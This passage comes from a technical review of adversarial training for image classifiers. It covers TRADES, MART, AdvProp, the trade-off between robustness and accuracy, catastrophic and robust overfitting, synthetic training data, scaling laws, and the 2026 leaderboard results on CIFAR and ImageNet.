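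$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

For example, a network with 90% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10%, a boundary error of 35% and a robust error of 45%.

TRADES gives each part its own term. The ordinary loss on the clean input addresses the natural error, and a penalty for disagreement between the clean and attacked outputs addresses the boundary error:

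$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

In this formula $f_\theta(x)$ is the full list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,v)=\sum_k u_k\log\frac{u_k}{v_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for the clean and attacked images. Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked image. The clean loss is 0.22 and the divergence is $0.8\log 2 + 0.2\log\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.33$. Multiplying the divergence by $\beta = 6$ gives a penalty of about 2.0, roughly nine times the clean loss, so the update mostly brings the two outputs closer together.

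The weight $\beta$ in TRADES sets the balance between accuracy on clean inputs and robustness to attack. When $\beta$ is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. When $\beta$ is very large, the best solution is a network that gives every input the same answer, which makes it robust but useless as a classifier.

Unlike the attack in PGD training, the inner attack in TRADES searches for the change that moves the output furthest from the clean output, whether or not the clean output is right. The difference between the two outputs is smallest at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and an attack starting there would never move. TRADES therefore starts the attack from a tiny random change. Because the penalty doesn't use the correct label, training can also apply it to unlabelled images, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does.

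Zhang and colleagues prove, for two labels, that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every possible data distribution. The version for ten labels is a heuristic extension. They measured the effect of $\beta$ with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, at a limit of about 8/255, and with 40-step PGD on MNIST, at a limit of 0.1:

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
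|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, each point of robust accuracy gained lowers clean accuracy more as the parameter increases. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. The digits are easy enough to classify that clean accuracy hardly drops.

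TRADES also gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than PGD training. A larger network with $\beta = 1$ reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With $\beta = 6$, clean accuracy fell to 84.9% and robust accuracy rose to 56.6%. TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Later work has kept $\beta = 6$, including *SORA* (2026), which uses TRADES as a baseline.

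### MART

Some training images fool the network before anyone has attacked them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, found that these images have a large influence on the final robustness. The choice of inner attack for them mattered little, but the choice of loss mattered a great deal. Their method, MART, therefore gives them more weight:

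$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) + \gamma\,\big(1-f_\theta(x)_y\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The weight $1-f_\theta(x)_y$ is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label on the clean image. If that probability is 0.95, the weight is 0.05. If it is 0.2, the weight is 0.8, sixteen times as much. The multiplier $\gamma$ has the same role as $\beta$ in TRADES, and *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also sets it to 6.

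Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds the term $-\log(1-\max_{k\neq y} f_\theta(x+\delta)_k)$ to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This term grows with the probability of the most likely wrong label, so training pushes that label's probability down most strongly. If the correct label has a probability of 0.5, the term is 0.69 when a single wrong label has the other 0.5, but only 0.11 when five wrong labels share it equally.

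Unlike TRADES, MART has no separate loss on the clean image. Its first term trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly, and the penalty keeps the clean output close to the attacked one. This suits misclassified images, for which agreement alone would only make the network give the same wrong answer on both images.

### AdvProp

Batch normalisation makes it harder to train on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a value averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones. A half-and-half batch averages 2, so the normalised values average below zero for clean images and above zero for attacked ones, and the later layers have to handle both. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless found it important to put both kinds in every batch. After training, the network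 normalises with averages accumulated during training. If it keeps only one set of averages, that set must serve both kinds of input.

AdvProp avoids the compromise by keeping two sets. Xie and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). The network has a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones, and shares all its other weights between them. Each training step attacks the batch through the auxiliary layers, computes the clean loss through the main layers and the adversarial loss through the auxiliary ones, and lowers the sum:

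$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{main}}(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{aux}}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers. AdvProp is meant to improve clean accuracy, and Xie and colleagues gained 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet with EfficientNet-B7, then a leading classifier. It is not meant as a defence, since the final network normalises every input as if it were clean, even when it has been attacked. The result shows that learning from adversarial examples need not reduce clean accuracy when the network doesn't also have to resist attacks.

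### A case in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification problem in which no training method can gain robustness without losing accuracy. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

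When $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. For high clean accuracy, a classifier should use the average rather than the strong feature.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift all the weak features against the label. The mean of their average then becomes $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

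Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help much. The strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels in about 5% of clean inputs, where the weak ones are right, and in about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong one is right. A classifier can't distinguish these two kinds of conflict. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of conflicts, because that gives the wrong label for 1% of clean inputs. Under attack, it then gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of inputs.

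The general proof follows the same lines. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature in a conflict, and $a$ the probability that it goes against both kinds of feature when they agree. Its clean error $e$ and its accuracy $r$ under this attack are

$$e=(1-p)\,q+p\,a,\qquad r=p\,q+(1-p)\,a$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, it follows that

$$r\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

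With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they hold even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, when the strong feature is right with probability $p \le 0.975$, the training method determines which end of this range a linear classifier reaches. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of $p$, because it puts no weight on weak features that the attacker can reverse.

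Tsipras and colleagues found some of the same pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels above a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most informative pixels produced a classifier even more robust than the adversarially trained one. With few training images of digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, which fits its early success as a regulariser, but the advantage shrank as they added images.

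This account remains influential. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle and links it to features that predict the label well but become unreliable when the input changes slightly.

### Does the cost come from the definition of robustness?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack of Tsipras and colleagues does not produce proper adversarial examples, because it changes the right answer. The numbers above support this. After the attack on a typical input with label +1, the weak features favour −1 by a factor of about 66 million, while the strong feature favours +1 by a factor of 19. Anyone who knew the distribution but didn't know about the attack would choose −1. Tsipras and colleagues, however, stress that the change is tiny compared with the strong feature, which remains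 intact.

Zhang and colleagues give a plainer example, in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose labels alternate. A classifier that matches the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust error is 100%, because an attacker who can move any input by $\varepsilon$ can always reach a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always outputs +1 is more robust, since its clean and robust errors are both 50%. But the attacker defeats the first classifier by moving each input to a stripe where the other label is correct.

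Pang and colleagues proposed a different target in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022). The usual robust loss compares the network's output on the attacked input with the label of the clean one. Theirs compares it with the true label probabilities $p^*$ at the attacked input itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} D\big(p^*(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

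Here $D$ measures the distance between two lists of probabilities. A network that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere makes this distance zero and is also the most accurate on clean inputs, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. In the striped example, the classifier that reproduces the stripes now counts as perfectly robust.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities at an altered image, so Pang and colleagues choose a $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality. Replacing $p^*(x+\delta)$ with $p^*(x)$ then changes the result by at most the distance between the two, which does not depend on the network. The resulting losses are much like the existing ones but use a true distance instead of the KL divergence.

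The new definition matters most where a small change alters the probable label. A person would nearly always give an ordinary photograph the same label after a change within a limit of 8/255. Benchmarks still count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label. Redefining the target can improve training, but it cannot explain most of the errors these benchmarks record.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

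Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, accept the usual definition but dispute that it forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on real images. They found that in standard image collections, images with different labels are far apart relative to the usual perturbation limits. If any two such images differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in at least one value, the boxes of allowed changes around them do not overlap. A classifier could then give every point in a box the label of the image at its centre, making it both fully accurate and fully robust on those images. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from the training methods.

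The argument proves that a suitable classifier exists for the images in the collection, but it doesn't show that training could find one that works on new images. Samples from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, practically any two inputs differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, far more than twice the attacker's limit of 0.06. The trade-off still holds for that problem because the classifier has to label inputs it has never seen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not imply perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs of images to be too rare to matter in test sets.

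Tsipras and colleagues showed that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable for some data, but nobody has shown that natural images are that kind of data. People easily recognise objects despite tiny changes to an image, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

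### The size of the cost

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have achieved. *VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel released in July 2026, adds this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of each robust model, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate on clean inputs.

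The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model the robust model is compared with. *VanillaBench* uses four: the best ordinary model on public leaderboards, the median one, the best one when the robust model was published, and one of the same design. The last comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have newer designs. Published accuracies for exactly the same design exist for only 90 of the 186 robust models, so Bunzel substituted a related design for another 94.

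| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

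Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs most for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels instead of ten. The loss is smallest under the ℓ2 limit, which allows the attacker smaller changes to the input.

The figures for exactly matching designs are the most reliable. Including the substitutes widens the CIFAR-100 gap to 17.5 points, but the reference accuracy for at least one substitute looks wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a stated gap of 20.2 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. *VanillaBench* gives exactly that figure for the substitute design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task.

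Even exactly matched models may have been trained on different data and with different settings. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data. The ImageNet reference models were trained with an older recipe, although better ones exist. Both choices probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

Only two models beat the ordinary reference model for their design, one on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit and the other on ImageNet, each by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.3 points. It combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

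The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the most recent on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, the ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, six points above the mean for all 98, and the most robust of them has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. With a fixed network and dataset, raising $\beta$ in TRADES increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Larger networks, more data and better training have improved both.

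## Overfitting, data and scale

A network overfits when it fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Adversarial training can lead to two other forms of overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to many-step attacks. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images slowly falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Extra training data reduces robust overfitting, and the most robust CIFAR-10 networks now rely on computer-generated images.

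### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against FGSM takes little compute, but the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast is better than free*, found that starting the attack at a random point in the perturbation set can prevent this. Their attack then takes one step and clips the result to the perturbation limit. Using this attack and a faster training recipe, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% robust accuracy in six minutes.

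The starting point and the step size matter a great deal. The table gives their results at a limit of 8/255, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Inner attack in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
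| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD with 7 steps, same fast recipe | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The step of 16/255 fails because it cancels the effect of the random start. The change to each value starts between −8/255 and 8/255, so a step of 16/255 always reaches or passes the limit, and every value ends up changed by exactly 8/255. With a step of 8/255, only about half the values end at the limit, and the rest land between no change and the full change. A network that trains only on full-sized changes can learn to handle those and still fail on smaller ones.

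Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training. But PGD training with the same fast recipe was 4.6 points more robust, though it took more than five times as long.

### Why one-step training collapses

FGSM relies on the loss being almost linear across the perturbation set, but nothing in one-step training keeps it that way. Suppose that $t$ is the fraction of the full FGSM change applied to an image, and that the loss along the way is

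$$L(t) = 0.1 + 8t(1-t)$$

The slope of the loss at the clean image is 8, so a linear estimate of the loss after the full change is 8.1. The true loss there is only 0.1, so the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. Halfway to the full change, the loss is 2.1 and the probability is 0.12. PGD reaches the halfway point in two steps, each a quarter of the limit. One-step training computes the loss only after the full change, where it is low, so the weights barely change.

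The failure then sustains itself, because once FGSM produces only harmless changes, the network is in effect training on clean images. It loses its robustness as its accuracy on clean images rises.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this batch by batch on CIFAR-10. The collapse took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD changes, which is 1 when their directions agree and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. It had begun to decline 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD meanwhile rose to 86%, an instance of gradient masking, so a developer who tested only with that weak attack would have seen an improvement.

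To find out why training does not recover, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the path, while robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. The gradient of the training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back towards the robust ones. This explains the lack of recovery better than it explains the start of the drift.

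*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the network learns to treat the one-step change as a trigger, like the planted pattern in a backdoor attack. This fits the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet, where a network apparently inferred the correct label from the FGSM change. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the weights and the other concerns what the network learns from the images.

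### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

Some remedies vary the attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes N-FGSM as starting from stronger random noise and not clipping the perturbation to the size limit. The overview in *SORA* includes other methods that adjust the step size during training or start each attack from perturbations that worked earlier.

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, acts on the curvature itself. It adds a penalty on the difference in direction between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point $\eta$ in the perturbation set:

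$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so its penalty is zero. In the example above, the slope changes from 8 at the clean image to −8 at the far end, and a reversal like this would produce a large penalty.

Pan's remedy acts on the weights. It keeps a running average $\bar\theta$, updated after every batch:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

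With $\tau = 0.9995$, the latest 75 batches contribute less than 4% of the weight average, so a sudden collapse hardly affects it at first. After each pass through the data, the program measures robust accuracy on held-out validation images. If this is more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average.

The results are sensitive to the timing of the reset. One run with a threshold of 8 points ended at 50.6% robust accuracy. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one pass later, after the average had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. Resets also failed to fix plain FGSM training, whose average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined them with a loss that keeps the outputs on clean and attacked images close.

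*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) supplies a common test for such methods, and Pan used its published results for comparison. They give robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.3% |
| FGSM from a random point | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% |
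| PGD | 44.3% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the best weights from each run, not the last. Results with random starts had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs, so a random start is not a reliable fix. Pan's method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them, but Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. A run took about an hour, half as long as PGD training.

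### Robust overfitting

PGD training usually avoids catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy on test images still tends to peak partway through and then decline. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented this pattern. Robust accuracy at first rises on both training and test images. It jumps on both when the learning rate drops, because smaller updates let the network fit finer detail. After that, the network increasingly fits details peculiar to the training images, so robust accuracy keeps rising on those images but falls on new ones.

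The inner attack works throughout training, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes robust around its training images, but this robustness doesn't carry over to other images. Long training harms ordinary image classifiers much less, and they often keep their test accuracy even after they fit every training image.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. The paper's measure of shared features also drops sharply in catastrophic overfitting. This is evidence that the loss accompanies both failures, though it could be a symptom rather than the cause.

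The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some validation images, attacks them after each pass through the training data, and keeps the weights with the highest robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is a poor guide because it can keep rising while robustness falls.

Rice and colleagues also argued that early stopping alone could match most of the gains over PGD reported for newer training methods. On RobustBench, their PGD-trained network has a robust accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 53.1% for TRADES and 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. Rice and colleagues' network was larger than the other two, which accounts for part of the difference.

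Weight averaging also helps. Late in training, different batches pull the weights back and forth, and averaging smooths out much of this movement. In the results that Pan compares, averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. The benchmark already keeps each run's best weights, so these gains come on top of early stopping.

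Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|\le\gamma\|\theta\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here $v$ is a small change to the weights, the same for all $n$ images in the batch, and $\gamma$ limits its size relative to the weights. Each training step has four parts:

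1. Attack the images as usual.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and move the weights by a small $v$ that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply the gradient step to the original weights.

Weight perturbation favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. If a tiny shift in the weights destroys a network's robustness, that robustness probably depends on accidental details of the training set. On RobustBench, a network trained with weight perturbation has 85.4% clean and 56.2% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for the TRADES network of the same design.

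### Why robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In a simple version of the problem, each example has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Input $i$ equals $y\mu_i$, where each $\mu_i$ is 1 or −1, plus zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 5. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.5.

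The learner doesn't know the $\mu_i$. It estimates them by flipping the sign of every example labelled −1 and averaging the results, and uses the estimates as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. Approximate accuracies follow from the normal distribution:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

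With one example, each weight is off by about 5 when its true size is 1. On a clean input, these errors are unrelated to the noise, so they mostly cancel across 3,072 inputs. The true weights add about 1 per input to the score in favour of the correct label. An attacker can follow the sign of every weight and lower the score by $0.5|w_i|$ on each input, which makes the errors add up. The weights average about 4.1 in size, so the attack removes about 2 per input, twice what the true weights add. With ten examples, the average size is 1.5 and the attack removes only 0.75 per input.

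Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this problem, because the true weights achieve nearly 100% on both. More data solves it, unlike the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where even full knowledge of the distribution does not help. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for problems of this type, no learning method can remove the need for more data. At a suitable noise level, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

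### Synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers extend the dataset by training an image generator on these images and using it to make new ones for each class, so the label of each new image is known. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains, give the best results.

RobustBench lists several networks of one large convolutional design, WideResNet-70-16, that differ in their synthetic data:

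| Year | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Other parts of the training also changed between these networks, so the improvement isn't all due to the images. But the last row suggests that image quality matters as much as quantity, since half as many images gave a better result.

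In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of synthetic images in the training data and kept everything else fixed. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information between them. Trained on real images alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Training on 90% synthetic images raised these to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on synthetic images alone did almost as well, at 94.4% and 73.6%.

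A generator trained on the same 50,000 pictures cannot add information about the world that they don't contain. Its images probably help because they force the network to be robust at millions of new points, which are harder to memorise than a small set repeated thousands of times. Wu and colleagues even used the final weights instead of stopping early.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow. Bartoldson and colleagues produced the first scaling laws for adversarial training in 2024. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came in seven levels of quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower FID is better, and their sets ranged from 35.5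 down to 1.65.

For a given image quality, one of their formulas is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. The third, $E$, is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Better images lower it, from 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 to a predicted 0.48 at an FID of zero.

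With good images, the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, but with the worst images, most of it should go into the network. By this standard, the previous record network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a smaller network on more images with the same computing budget. The smaller network had 79 million weights and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the old one, which had 267 million weights.

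Their largest run used 300 million different synthetic images and a WideResNet with 94 layers. It reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy and required more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people score about the same. Matching them would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation of their largest run, so the estimate extrapolates very far, and it assumes the same training method and family of networks. It is a good reason not to rely on scale alone, but it doesn't limit what a better method could achieve.

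### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The test images may explain the ceiling of 90%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

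In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the picture look like another class, and most people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. CIFAR-10's low resolution does not fully explain this, since people were on average 25% less accurate on the 2,629 attacked images than on the clean versions.

If people correctly labeled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises this estimate to 96.5% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

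The perturbation set should contain only changes that preserve the correct label, but at 8/255 some changes to these small images alter the correct label. Attacks on robust networks are especially likely to produce such changes, because a network that does not respond to faint patterns can often be fooled only by altering the visible object. Perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark is therefore the wrong goal.

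Invalid images make up only 28% of the record network's errors. The people also had an easier task than the network, because the attack targeted only the network. The 90.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from just three people, all from the research team.

### More data without adversarial training

Large datasets also give some protection to ordinary networks, at least against cruder attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, most of them not adversarially trained, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks were black-box, had no norm limit, and included coloured geometric masks laid over the picture, image corruptions, and artistic versions of the objects.

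On average, ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the fitted rate fell only from about 36% to 23%. Having ten times more weights lowered the rate by 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more data, so these simple comparisons don't fully separate the two effects.

Careful selection of images could make up for a smaller dataset. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the most robust model, DINOv2-G, slightly less often than against models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web. Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary networks on masked images. These networks learned to handle masks with new shapes, but not new colours.

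Zimmerli and colleagues' attacks did not use gradients to search for each model's weak points, so these results do not show that data alone would protect a network against a white-box attacker.

### Vision transformers and the best scores in 2026

Convolutional networks long held the CIFAR-10 records because vision transformers overfit such a small dataset, until synthetic images were used in training. The largest transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than that of the previous record network, by Bartoldson and colleagues. Part of the improvement came from long training. The same design had a robust accuracy of 72.2% after 2,000 passes through the training data and 75.0% after 10,000.

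On ImageNet, transformers and newer convolutional designs perform similarly. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that replacing the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers made networks more robust under the ℓ∞ limit used in training. The gain was even larger under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, which were not used in training.

The best results on the public leaderboard are now two years old or more.

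| Benchmark | Best leaderboard model, clean accuracy | Best leaderboard model, robust accuracy | Wu and colleagues, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% (AutoAttack only) | – |

The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench's April 2026 tables, which rank models by the strongest known attack on each. Those tables do not include the transformers of Wu and colleagues. The ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench*, which uses only AutoAttack scores.

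This difference matters because VanillaBench ranks another model, MeanSparse, first on CIFAR-10 with 75.3%. MeanSparse adds a step to an adversarially trained network to remove small variations in its internal values. On RobustBench, an attack adapted to that step lowered its score to 73.1%, below the 73.7% of the network it was built on. Adapted attacks also lowered the scores of two other MeanSparse models, one on each CIFAR dataset, by 3.1 and 2.5 points. The ImageNet leader is also a MeanSparse model, so its 62.1% is probably a few points too high.

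## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Adapted attacks reduced the robust accuracy of the MeanSparse models by only two or three points, whereas they have eliminated nearly all the robust accuracy of other defences.

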